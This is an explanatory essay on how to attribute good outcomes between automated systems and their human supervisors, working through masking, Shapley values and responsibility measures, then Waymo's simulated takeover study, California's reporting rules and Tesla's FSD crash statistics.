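# Attributing good outcomes between an AI system and its human supervisors

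## What it means to say that the machine or the human did the work

Many AI systems have a supervisor, a person who can correct, stop, approve or guide them, such as the driver of a partly automated car or a programmer who approves the steps of a coding agent (a program that carries out software tasks by itself). Attribution is the attempt to say how much of a good result the system and the supervisor each produced. It matters most when somebody wants to give the machine more autonomy. Misattribution, or crediting one with the other's work, can lead an organisation to remove a supervisor it needs or to pay people to watch a system that works as well without them.

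Suppose two hospitals each use an AI system to draft discharge letters, and a nurse at each checks the drafts before they go out. Over a year, each hospital sends 1,000 letters, ten of them with a serious error. At the first hospital, the system made 20 serious errors and the nurse caught 10. At the second, it made 200 and the nurse caught 190. Anyone who looks only at the letters sent sees a 99% success rate at both hospitals. If the nurses stopped checking, the rate would fall to 98% at the first hospital and 80% at the second.

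*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a paper on how to pay people who check AI output, gives a simple formula for the accuracy of that output. If the machine errs with probability p and the supervisor catches an error with probability q, the accuracy is 1 − p(1 − q). This is the joint performance of machine and supervisor. The supervisor's catch rate, q, is 50% at the first hospital and 95% at the second. The machine-alone performance, meaning what the machine would achieve in the same conditions with no supervisor, is 1 − p. Joint performance alone is not enough to determine both p and q, so a high catch rate can hide a high error rate. This is called masking.

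### How a supervisor contributes

A log of the nurses' corrections would be enough to distinguish the two hospitals. In general, though, such logs are enough to attribute outcomes only if correcting errors is all a supervisor does and the corrections are right. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyses an experiment in which people who consulted a chatbot sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The rate was 8.6% with the stronger of two models and 12.3% with the weaker.

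A supervisor also chooses which outputs to use. If a machine produces one good draft in five and an expert discards the other four, readers see only the good one, and the machine looks excellent. How much this selection adds depends on how well the person can tell good outputs from bad. Riedl and Weidmann examined an older dataset in which 1,621 people answered questions either alone or with fixed AI advice that they could accept or ignore. The people with advice gained almost entirely by deferring to the AI when it was right, and they got only 21–38% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought. On every question that the AI got wrong, they did worse than the people who had no advice.

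Steering is harder to see. The person writes the instructions, breaks up the problem and rephrases the question, and the machine gives an answer it would not have given to the bare question. In the main dataset of Riedl and Weidmann, 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, both now well out of date. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and Llama alone got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised them by an estimated 16. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, which simply copying its answers does not explain.

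Skill at working with the AI was also partly separate from skill at the questions. Even on the highest estimate of how closely the two are related, solo skill did not predict at least 38% of the variation in collaborative skill. A test of the human alone therefore does not fully measure what the human contributes to the pair. The AI system can also influence the human's work. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, points out that a person may write every sentence of a text while the AI system shapes its angle, or may plan a text that the system then writes. A reader could not tell from the finished text which of these had happened.

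Finally, a supervisor can improve results just by being seen to watch. The system may behave better when there are signs of oversight, or its operators may take more care because they expect an inspection. This contribution does not appear in a log of interventions, and it ends when the supervisor leaves.

### The four conditions

Each of these contributions makes a difference to the result. Saying that the nurse contributed means that the letters would have been worse without the nurse. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different. To make such claims about both the human and the machine, an evaluator needs results for the same tasks under four conditions: with neither at work, with the human alone, with the machine alone, and with both.

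*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds its theory on the same four terms. The baseline is the best decision possible with no information, and the paper measures how far the human's information, the AI's information, and the two combined improve on it. The value the AI adds to a human is the value of their combined information minus the value of the human's information alone. This can be far smaller than the value of the AI's information by itself if the AI mostly repeats what the human knows, but it can also be larger.

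Suppose the success rate is 0% with neither the human nor the machine, 85% with the human alone, 90% with the machine alone and 97% with both. Removing the human lowers the rate by 7 points, and removing the machine lowers it by 12. Engineers use the term ablation for a test that removes one part of a system and measures the change. When that part is the supervisor, the test is called an oversight-removal study. The two ablations together account for 19 of the 97 points.

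The other 78 are easiest to account for if we make the simplifying assumption that the pair succeeds on a task whenever at least one of them would have succeeded alone. A hundred tasks then divide as follows.

| Tasks | Human alone | Machine alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | success | success | success |
| 12 | failure | success | success |
| 7 | success | failure | success |
| 3 | failure | failure | failure |

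On 78 tasks, either party alone would have been enough. With this redundancy, an ablation can make both look almost useless, because when one is removed, the other covers most of the loss. The table also shows that their weaknesses overlap somewhat. Both fail on 3 tasks in 100, whereas if their failures were independent, both would fail on 1.5 (10% of 15%).

Real pairs violate the assumption in both directions, since people overrule correct outputs and pairs also solve problems that neither member could solve alone. The success rate with neither the machine nor the human is also often well above zero. In a screening programme where one person in a hundred is ill, labelling everyone healthy is right 99% of the time. An evaluator who ignores this will credit the machine and the doctor with successes that needed neither of them.

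Redundancy is even harder to handle when judging a single event. If a party causes a success only when the task would have failed without it, then neither the human nor the machine caused the success on any of the 78 tasks, because either could have done the task alone. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes an earlier measure, by other researchers, that avoids this result. It sets an agent's responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the agent's action. On a task that only the machine could do, N is 0 for the machine, so it gets full responsibility. On one of the 78 tasks, N is 1 for each party, because the other would have to fail, so each gets half.

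### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture, gives a fuller answer. Imagine that the parties join one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average over all the orders in which they could have joined. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which applies the idea to groups of AI agents, gives the standard formula. For a party i in a group N, it is

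φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every subgroup that leaves out i, v is the result that a subgroup achieves, and |S| is the number of its members.

Two parties can be added in two orders. If the human comes first, the human adds 85 points and the machine then adds 12. If the machine comes first, it adds 90 and the human adds 7. The human's average is (85 + 7)/2 = 46 and the machine's is (90 + 12)/2 = 51. These shares sum to the full 97, whereas the ablations left some of it unassigned. Each party gets credit for the tasks in the table that only it could do, plus half of the 78 that either could do.

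As a way of dividing a bonus this is reasonable. It does not predict what happens when the human leaves. A different pair shows how badly it can fail at that:

| | Neither | Human alone | Machine alone | Both | Human's share | Machine's share | Loss if the human leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0 | 85 | 90 | 97 | 46 | 51 | 7 |
| Second pair | 0 | 20 | 25 | 97 | 46 | 51 | 72 |

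The two machines have identical Shapley values, but the first could work alone with a modest loss in performance, while the second would fail on three tasks out of four. A decision about autonomy depends on how joint performance compares with the machine's performance alone. Reporting only shares of credit hides this comparison because the shares are averages.

### The share of the action that the machine does not determine

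Outcomes are sometimes unavailable, or arrive years later. The ResQu model of Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, needs only the actions. It applies information theory to repeated decisions in which a machine classifies something and a human then acts. Call the machine's classification Y and the human's action X. The entropy of X, written H(X), measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about the action before seeing anything: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows what the machine indicated. The human's causal responsibility is the ratio of the two:

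Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

If the machine's output fully determines what the human does, no uncertainty about the human's actions remains and the ratio is 0. If the human's actions are independent of the machine, the ratio is 1.

A factory inspector, for example, has a warning light that turns red for half of the items, and follows it nine times in ten, whatever its colour. The inspector therefore rejects half of the items, so the entropy of the decisions, H(X), is 1 bit. Once the light's colour is known, the remaining uncertainty, H(X,Y) − H(Y), is about 0.47 bits. Dividing this by H(X) gives the inspector's responsibility, about 47%. That is perhaps more than most people would guess for someone who departs from the light one time in ten.

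The formula does not take into account whether the human is right. An inspector who overrides the light at random in a tenth of cases scores 47%, and so does an inspector who overrides it exactly when it is wrong, provided its errors fall equally on the two colours. The formula also gives the human no credit for duplicating the machine's abilities. If inspector and light were both infallible, the inspector's share would be zero because the light would determine every action, even though the inspector could do the job without it. The score is best read as a measure of influence. Douer and Meyer intended it partly as a check on official assurances that a human remains "in the loop", and a score near zero is a good reason to doubt such an assurance.

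Douer and Meyer later tested the model on 60 students in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). The students judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was intact or defective, with a red or green light to help. The experiment varied how hard the rectangles were to tell apart and how accurate the light was. In most conditions, the students' measured share was close to that of a perfectly rational person. The exception was when the rectangles were hard to tell apart and the light was accurate. The students' optimal share was then 12%, but their actual share was 46%. They relied too much on their own judgment, and did worse with the light than the light would have done alone. Their combined sensitivity, a standard measure of the ability to tell defective items from intact ones, was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the light. A second experiment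 with 30 students repeated the result. A large human share can therefore be a sign that the human is making the outcome worse.

The students judged their own contribution fairly accurately. Across six conditions in the two experiments, their average self-ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares. In the statistical analysis, however, the strongest link between the students' situation and their self-ratings ran through how good the light seemed to them, so they do not seem to have judged mainly by observing their own influence. If that holds outside the laboratory, a supervisor's account of who did the work is largely an opinion about the machine, and it would probably mislead when the machine looks better than it is.

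Entropy is calculated over many repetitions, so the ratio is undefined for a single event. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, offer two other measures for single events: how far the human's own evidence shaped the best available estimate, and how reasonable the action was given that estimate. In their example, a system reports a signal, and on that evidence alone the probability of a signal is 72%. Based on the human's own observation alone, it is 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, which is much nearer to the human's figure, and the human's share in forming this estimate is 79%. The human rejects the item, and it turns out to be a signal. The decision was still entirely reasonable, because such errors will happen 8% of the time.

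### What each party could have known

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) also considers whether a decision was reasonable when it was made, though it deals only with bad outcomes. It uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify how each variable in a system depends on the others. An analyst can replace one equation, such as the rule for when the AI hands a case to a human, and compute what would have happened. A policy's blameworthiness is the amount by which it raises the probability of the bad outcome compared with an alternative policy, or zero if it does not raise it.

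One scheme for attributing individual errors compares the human-AI pair with a human working alone. An error is avoidable if the human alone would have got the case right, and inevitable otherwise. The scheme was demonstrated on chest X-rays, with a weak neural network as the AI and a stronger network standing in for the doctor. The weak network was meant to flag cases where its prediction was uncertain. The analysis found 73 avoidable errors, 2 inevitable errors that the network had flagged, and 83 inevitable errors that it had not.

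Flagging the 83 cases would have changed nothing, since the stand-in doctor also got them wrong, so a purely counterfactual account would not blame the AI. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and the designers of the flagging rule responsible, because at the time nothing justified assuming that asking was pointless. They judge conduct by what a responsible system ought to have known. For the same reason, they reject Shapley values for blame, which tend to concentrate it on whoever contributes most to the task. The drawback is that someone has to decide what each party ought to have known, and this cannot be determined from the data. A similar standard for good outcomes would deny full credit to a machine that guessed without asking and happened to be right.

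### Vigilance that depends on reliability

All of these methods assume that the human and the machine have fixed abilities that an evaluator can measure once. Douer and Meyer warn that their average measure does not directly apply when learning or fatigue changes how people behave. Supervisors' behavior normally does change, because how closely people watch a machine depends on how often it fails.

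In 1993, the aviation psychologists Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that after about 20 minutes, operators were substantially worse at detecting automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. The effect vanished when monitoring was the operators' only task, so part of the explanation seems to be that people shift their attention to other work. A field experiment suggests that the quality of the automation also affects how closely people check it. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI help of differing quality. According to the online magazine Big Think, recruiters with the better AI spent less effort on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did worse than those with the poorer AI.

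Vigilance can also fade within a few minutes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced silent defects, errors that passed the visible checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71. They caught 12 of 24 directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small and come from different mixes of tasks, and overall there was no difference between defects that came before a visible failure and those that came after one. The finding on confidence rests on more data, with participants rating their confidence that the solution was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed.

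The two hospitals' results are what the model in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) predicts for two equally careful nurses, one with a bad machine and one with a good one. The model gives the best time to spend checking an output when finding an existing error takes κ minutes on average, letting it through loses c minutes, and repairing it takes R minutes. Checking is worthwhile only when the machine's error rate is above κ/(c − R). Above that threshold, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of outputs that go out with an error stays at the threshold, whatever the machine's error rate. If κ is 5 minutes and c − R is 500, the threshold is 1%. With these values, a nurse spends about 15 minutes on each letter from a system that errs 20% of the time, and about three and a half on each letter from a system that errs 2% of the time. In both cases, ten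 letters in 1,000 go out with an error.

In the model, the supervisor knows the machine's error rate, but real supervisors may not find it out. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which supervisors may never learn whether the machine is better than they are, because they verify selectively and explore too little. For example, a person who always overrules a certain kind of output does not discover how often it was right. Money may not solve the problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* gives a proof that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping a supervisor attentive grows without limit as the machine improves.

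An evaluator therefore cannot measure a catch rate with one machine and assume it will hold with another. Suppose the second hospital, whose nurse catches 95% of errors, installs the first hospital's system, which makes 20 errors in the year's 1,000 letters. At the old catch rate, a planner would expect one bad letter a year. If the nurse adjusts as Lijo's model predicts, the catch rate falls to 50% and ten bad letters go out, as many as with the old system. Although the nurse's skill is unchanged, removing the nurse would have raised the share of bad letters by 19 percentage points with the old system and would raise it by 1 with the new.

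## Waymo's test drivers: simulating what the car would have done

A hospital could find out what its nurse adds by suspending the checks for a month and counting the bad letters. If a company testing self-driving cars on public roads did the same, the errors it counted would be collisions. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, faced this problem in 2019. Its cars drove themselves around the eastern suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, mostly with a trained operator behind the wheel who could take over at any moment. The company was starting to offer rides with nobody behind the wheel, so it needed to know how much of its good record was due to the operators.

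*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) used simulation to estimate, for each time an operator took over, what the car would have done in the next few seconds if the operator had not intervened. The software studied is long obsolete, but Waymo has since built up a large record of driving without operators, which readers can compare with the old estimate.

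### Replaying a takeover

Waymo calls any switch from automated to manual driving a disengagement, whatever the reason. To analyze one, engineers gave a simulator the car's recorded position, orientation, speed and acceleration at that instant, along with its sensor recordings, and let Waymo's driving software continue the drive in simulation. They used the software version that had been on the car at the time. A newer version would have had an unfair advantage, because Waymo had already used the 2019 disengagements to improve it.

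The engineers then checked whether the simulated car ever occupied the same space as another road user. In this check the other road users moved exactly as they had in reality, which can produce collisions that would never have happened. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a Waymo car that starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, with another vehicle behind it. The operator sees that the pedestrian does not mean to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed. In the simulation nobody takes over, so the Waymo car keeps slowing. The vehicle behind had no need to slow in reality, so its recorded path runs into the simulated car, although a real driver would have braked.

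Where the recorded movements no longer fitted the simulation, the engineers replaced them with a model of how people react. In the model, a driver responds to unexpected events after a reaction time and within the limits of human braking and steering. Waymo calibrated its models on recordings of real collisions and near-collisions, and used different models for heavy trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. If the simulated paths still met, the engineers counted the event as a contact. They then graded its severity from S0 (no injury expected) to S3 (possible critical injuries), based on the object struck, the speed and the angle of impact.

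### What the operators kept out of the record

The operators supervised 6.1 million miles in 2019. The study also covers 65,000 miles that the cars drove with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. It includes every kind of contact, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car, so its totals cannot be compared with police statistics.

In more than 99.9% of disengagements, the simulation produced no contact. In 27 cases, it produced a contact that the operator had prevented. Another 20 contacts actually happened. Two of these followed a takeover and would have been moderately worse without it, so Schwall and colleagues counted them by their simulated outcomes. The totals were therefore 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts, none graded above S1, the level at which there is at least a 10% chance of a minor injury.

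Simulation therefore supplies 29 of the 47 events, or 62%. This share is slightly too low as a measure of what the operators did, because one of the 18 actual contacts happened in a driverless car, which had no operator. Among supervised cars, the share is 29 of 46, or 63%. The operators prevented 27 of those 29 contacts and made the other two milder.

Their help was very uneven across the kinds of collision:

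| Kind of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (vehicles crossing or turning) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Other vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hitting the stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The operators' interventions masked the kind of danger the cars faced as well as its size. The actual contacts alone would suggest that the main risk to a Waymo car was another driver hitting it from behind, usually at low speed while it waited in traffic. An operator can do little about that. At intersections, where an alert operator can often do something, the operators prevented or softened 14 of 15 contacts.

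The operators' share was also larger among the more severe events. Eight contacts were severe enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles, and five of those were simulated. One of the other three was the driverless collision, so five of the seven supervised contacts were simulated. Among all supervised contacts, 13 of 16 at S1 were simulated, compared with 16 of 30 at S0. These numbers are small, but they are evidence against the idea that operators mostly prevented scratches.

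Schwall and colleagues stress that other road users had broken a rule or driven badly in nearly all of the 47 events, including the eight most severe. This affects who is to blame, but it does not reduce what the operators contributed. In four of the simulated contacts, the Waymo car was slowing to turn right, with its signal on, when another vehicle tried to pass it on the right. The operators took over each time and avoided a collision. In the simulations, the software went ahead with the turn and the vehicles collided.

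### The masking formula

In the hospital example, the share of bad letters was p(1 − q). A safety driver can also do harm, for instance by swerving when the car had the situation in hand, so the formula for driving needs one more term:

observed rate = m × (1 − q) + h

Here m, the rate of contacts the machine would have alone, replaces p, and h is the rate of contacts that happen only because the operator took over. Solving for m gives m = (observed rate − h) / (1 − q).

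With an operator on board, Waymo's cars had 19 real contacts in 6.1 million miles, or 3.1 per million. If "catching" means preventing a contact outright, q is 27/46, about 59%. Schwall and colleagues list no contact that a takeover caused, so we can take h as zero. The machine-alone rate is then 3.1/0.41, or about 7.5 per million miles. On these figures, removing the operators would have multiplied the number of contacts by 2.4.

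The formula can't be used to check the simulation, because q comes from the same simulated contacts. An observed rate of 3.1 per million would also fit a machine-alone rate of 6.2 per million if operators caught half of the contacts, 31 if they caught 90%, and 311 if they caught 99%.

Setting h to zero is also an assumption. Adding every real contact to the simulated ones makes sense only if all the real ones would have happened anyway. If three of the 19 had happened only because of a takeover, the machine-alone total would drop from 46 to 43, and the catch rate would rise to 63%.

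The catch rate also would not carry over to other supervisors, such as the owners of partly automated Teslas. Waymo picked operators with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving, restricted their phone use and monitored them continually for drowsiness. The operators did not have to steer or navigate, so they could focus fully on being ready to take over. Schwall and colleagues expected them to avoid collisions better than a person driving manually.

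### One collision in 65,000 miles

At the estimated rate of 7.5 contacts per million miles, the 65,000 driverless miles should have produced about half a contact. There was one, when another vehicle hit the back of a Waymo car. That is a rate of 15 per million miles, twice the estimate, but one contact tells us almost nothing about the true rate. If contacts happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the exact 95% interval for an observed count of one is 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing by 0.065 million miles gives a range of about 0.4 to 86 contacts per million miles.

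The bottom of that range is well below the cars' rate of 3.1 per million with operators on board, so the driverless result is consistent with the operators having prevented no contacts. If the true rate were at the top of the range, the operators would have been preventing 96% of contacts. The one collision was also of a kind that operators could seldom prevent.

Waymo's first million miles without an operator gave a somewhat better check. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) lists 20 contacts over those miles, with no reported injuries. The 95% interval for that rate is 12 to 31 per million miles, clearly above the Phoenix estimate of 7.5. This does not prove that the simulation undercounted contacts, because by then Waymo was also operating in California, with later software, and dense city streets probably bring more minor bumps than the Phoenix suburbs.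 But the Phoenix estimate would have been a poor forecast for driverless cars elsewhere.

### How the simulation could go wrong

The reaction models belong to Waymo, which makes them hard for outsiders to test. They are also deterministic, so a given situation always produces the same reaction, while real drivers differ in how quickly they respond and whether they are looking at the road. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated collisions might therefore never have happened, and that some of the simulated near misses might have been collisions if the other driver had been distracted.

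There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. If fewer than one disengagement in 1,000 led to a simulated contact, and 27 did, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements. Suppose that 1,000 of the apparently harmless ones each had a 3% chance of ending in a contact. They would add 30 expected contacts, more than the operators' total of 27, but a model that gives one answer per case would count none of them. Schwall and colleagues mention assigning probabilities to outcomes as a possible improvement, though it would add complexity.

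The analysts' judgment also affected individual cases. Late one night, a vehicle came towards a Waymo car in the wrong lane. In the simulation, the Waymo car braked to a complete stop and the other vehicle hit it at 29 miles per hour. This was one of the five severe simulated contacts, and it happened only because the analysts assumed that the other driver, who seemed to be badly impaired or tired, would take no evasive action. The assumption is sensible, but a different one could have removed the collision from the count.

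Simulating only a few seconds limits the guesswork about what other people would have done. This suits errors that quickly lead to a crash, but could miss a wrong turn that leads to one half a minute later. The simulation also stops at the first impact. Schwall and colleagues defend this with police data from similar roads, in which 99% of collisions between vehicles were not followed by a worse one.

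Schwall and colleagues note that 6.1 million miles was far too few to estimate the rate of the most serious crashes, with or without an operator. They point to Waymo's closed-course tests and other simulations for evidence about that rate.

### Counting takeovers

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements annually, a much simpler measure than simulation. Outsiders used the reports to compare companies by miles per disengagement. Robohub (2019) noted that Waymo's figure had risen from 5,600 to 11,000 miles, but called disengagements "a messy statistic". Companies reported different things, some drove on harder roads than others, and safety drivers learn to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable.

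The disengagement rate depends heavily on which disengagements are counted. In the Phoenix study, Waymo counted every switch to manual driving and recorded more than 27,000 in 6.1 million miles, or at least one every 226 miles. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, covered only cases in which the technology failed or safety required the driver to take control. This difference in definition probably explains most of the gap between the Phoenix rate and California's one every 11,000 miles, although the places and years differ as well.

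Even with a uniform definition, the disengagement count would depend on the supervisor as well as the car. The same car would have more disengagements with a nervous operator than with an inattentive one. A company that wants a better number can tell its operators to wait longer before they step in, which makes the testing more dangerous. The count also gives every disengagement the same weight, although some matter far more than others. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the Phoenix disengagements prevented a contact, but in 2021 a test car from another company, Pony.ai, hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds after a rounding error caused its automation to shut itself off.

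California dropped the requirement in April 2026. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV (the state's Department of Motor Vehicles) explains that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) sets out what companies must report now:

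- crashes, which companies with a permit for commercial service previously did not have to report to the state
- total miles driven
- each time a test driver takes over in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that stops the automation from reliably doing its part of the driving
- immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely
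- for cars still in testing, hard braking on roads with a limit of at least 35 miles per hour (a loss of 3 metres per second or more, at over 5 metres per second squared, for at least half a second).

These reports depend more on how the machine performs and less on how nervous the operator is. But they don't cover what would have happened without the operator, and the definition of a system failure may exclude the interventions that matter most for attribution. In the four right-turn cases in Phoenix, nothing in the published account suggests a malfunction. The software made a turn that a person would have held back from. If such takeovers don't count as responses to a system failure, a company can have many of them without reporting any.

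Immobilisation reports provide a different kind of missing evidence. When a car with a test driver gets stuck, the driver takes the wheel and moves it, so there is little evidence of the problem until cars operate without test drivers. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and driverless Waymo cars stopped in the road.

### The record without a driver

When nobody is at the wheel, an evaluator can observe m directly, at least if "alone" still allows for remote assistance, advice that a distant human sends to a car that drives itself. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles in this way by the end of June 2026, all of them on surface streets for the purposes of its safety figures. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes whoever was at fault:

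| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

In 2019's supervised driving, there were two actual contacts that set off an airbag, or 0.3 per million miles. In simulations of the car alone, the total rose to seven, or 1.1 per million. The driverless cars' rate of 0.29 is close to that of the 2019 car and its operator together, though two collisions are too few for a firm comparison and the mix of cities has changed. Operators made the most difference at intersections in 2019, and the driverless cars have had 15 injury crashes between vehicles there, compared with 404 expected of human drivers over the same distance. The improvement is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169,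 and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Together, the airbag rates and the types of crash suggest that Waymo's engineers have since built into the software much of what the operators used to supply.

Unlike the 2020 study, the comparison with human drivers tests whether the car alone is safer than the people who would otherwise be driving. It doesn't test whether adding an operator would make the car safer still. The result also depends on how the human crash rate is calculated. Waymo starts from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported.

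The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, made its own comparison. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that crash counts are hard to compare because companies have had to report even trivial bumps by self-driving cars, while about half of all human crashes go unreported. The researchers started with the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, then the incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. For example, they counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but not merely because someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

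This left 89 crashes involving Waymo cars, 64 of them in driverless operation. Those 64 crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles, amount to 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers had in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. That is almost exactly Waymo's own figure, which is good evidence that the company's choice of method does not explain the overall result.

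The rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. Waymo's own figures show the largest fall in injury crashes, 90%, in San Francisco. The two San Francisco numbers cover different years and different kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighting towards the streets it uses most may also raise the human rate there. Because results vary so much between cities, a single national percentage is a poor guide to how the cars will do in a new one.

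IIHS could not calculate crash rates for any other company, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven or whether a human driver was present during those miles. Waymo is the only one that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. The lack of supervised mileage also makes attribution harder at Waymo, where 25 of the 89 crashes happened under supervision. With that mileage, a researcher could compare crash rates with and without operators over the same years. The comparison would not cleanly isolate the effect of removing oversight, since companies tend to keep operators in the car for new software and unfamiliar places, but it would use real contacts instead of simulated ones.

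None of these figures covers Waymo's freeway driving. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that another had tried to pass police officers slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the construction-site incidents involved no collisions or injuries, so they would not count toward a crash rate. A simulation that ran for a few seconds and checked for contact might not have flagged them either. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, and that this was the second such halt in California that year.

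Waymo's service on city streets continued during the ban. Under the April 2026 rules, the DMV can restrict a company by road type, area, weather or hours of operation, and can require a test driver in the car under particular conditions. Before those rules, its only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke the whole permit.

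## Tesla: a supervised safety record and the removal of the monitor

Tesla has far more supervised driving than Waymo had in 2019, but most of its supervisors are customers. Owners who use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, let the software steer, accelerate and brake while they watch the road and stay ready to take over. Since June 2025 Tesla has also run a robotaxi service, which began in Austin, Texas, with an employee called a safety monitor in each car. It began removing the monitors in January 2026. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company promises unsupervised driving in customers' own cars next year.

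### What the supervised figures measure

In February 2026 Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles driven in North America with FSD engaged, or one every 5.3 million miles (Drive Tesla Canada, *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*). A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. According to Electrek, Tesla estimates that the average US driver has one every 660,000 miles, which makes FSD look eight times safer.

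Much of that factor of eight comes from the choice of comparison. The average car on North American roads is more than 12 years old and often lacks features such as automatic emergency braking. A better comparison is with Teslas that have these features and a human at the wheel. Tesla's *Article 39*, an evidence dashboard named after the European approval rule it addresses, makes this comparison for January to October 2025:

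| Type of road | FSD, major collisions per million miles | Manual Teslas | Difference | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% | 63% | 46% |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% | 11% | 10% |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% | 22% | 33% |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% | 4% | 11% |
| All roads | 0.200 | 0.507 | −61% | 100% | 100% |

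The bottom row overstates FSD's advantage, because owners use it most on highways, where everyone crashes less. If the manually driven Teslas had driven FSD's mix of roads, with their own collision rate on each type of road, they would have had 0.394 major collisions per million miles. FSD's rate is 49% lower than that.

Tesla argues that this is the most direct comparison available, since both groups come from one fleet and report crashes through the same sensors. It counts crashes regardless of fault. It also counts a crash against FSD if the software was on at any point in the five seconds before it, so the crash still counts if the owner takes over at the last moment. For other factors to explain the whole halving, the manual miles on each type of road would have to be about twice as dangerous for reasons unrelated to FSD.

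In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman criticized an earlier release of the figures because owners choose when to use FSD and probably choose the easier miles. FSD reportedly turns itself off in sun glare, which leaves a person driving when driving is hardest. Owners who pay for FSD may also be safer drivers than those who don't. Koopman considers the five-second window too short, because a surprised driver can take longer than that to react, and federal crash reporting uses 30 seconds. Some of the worst crashes may never reach Tesla's database because they destroy the equipment that would report them. Koopman concludes that a like-for-like comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving.

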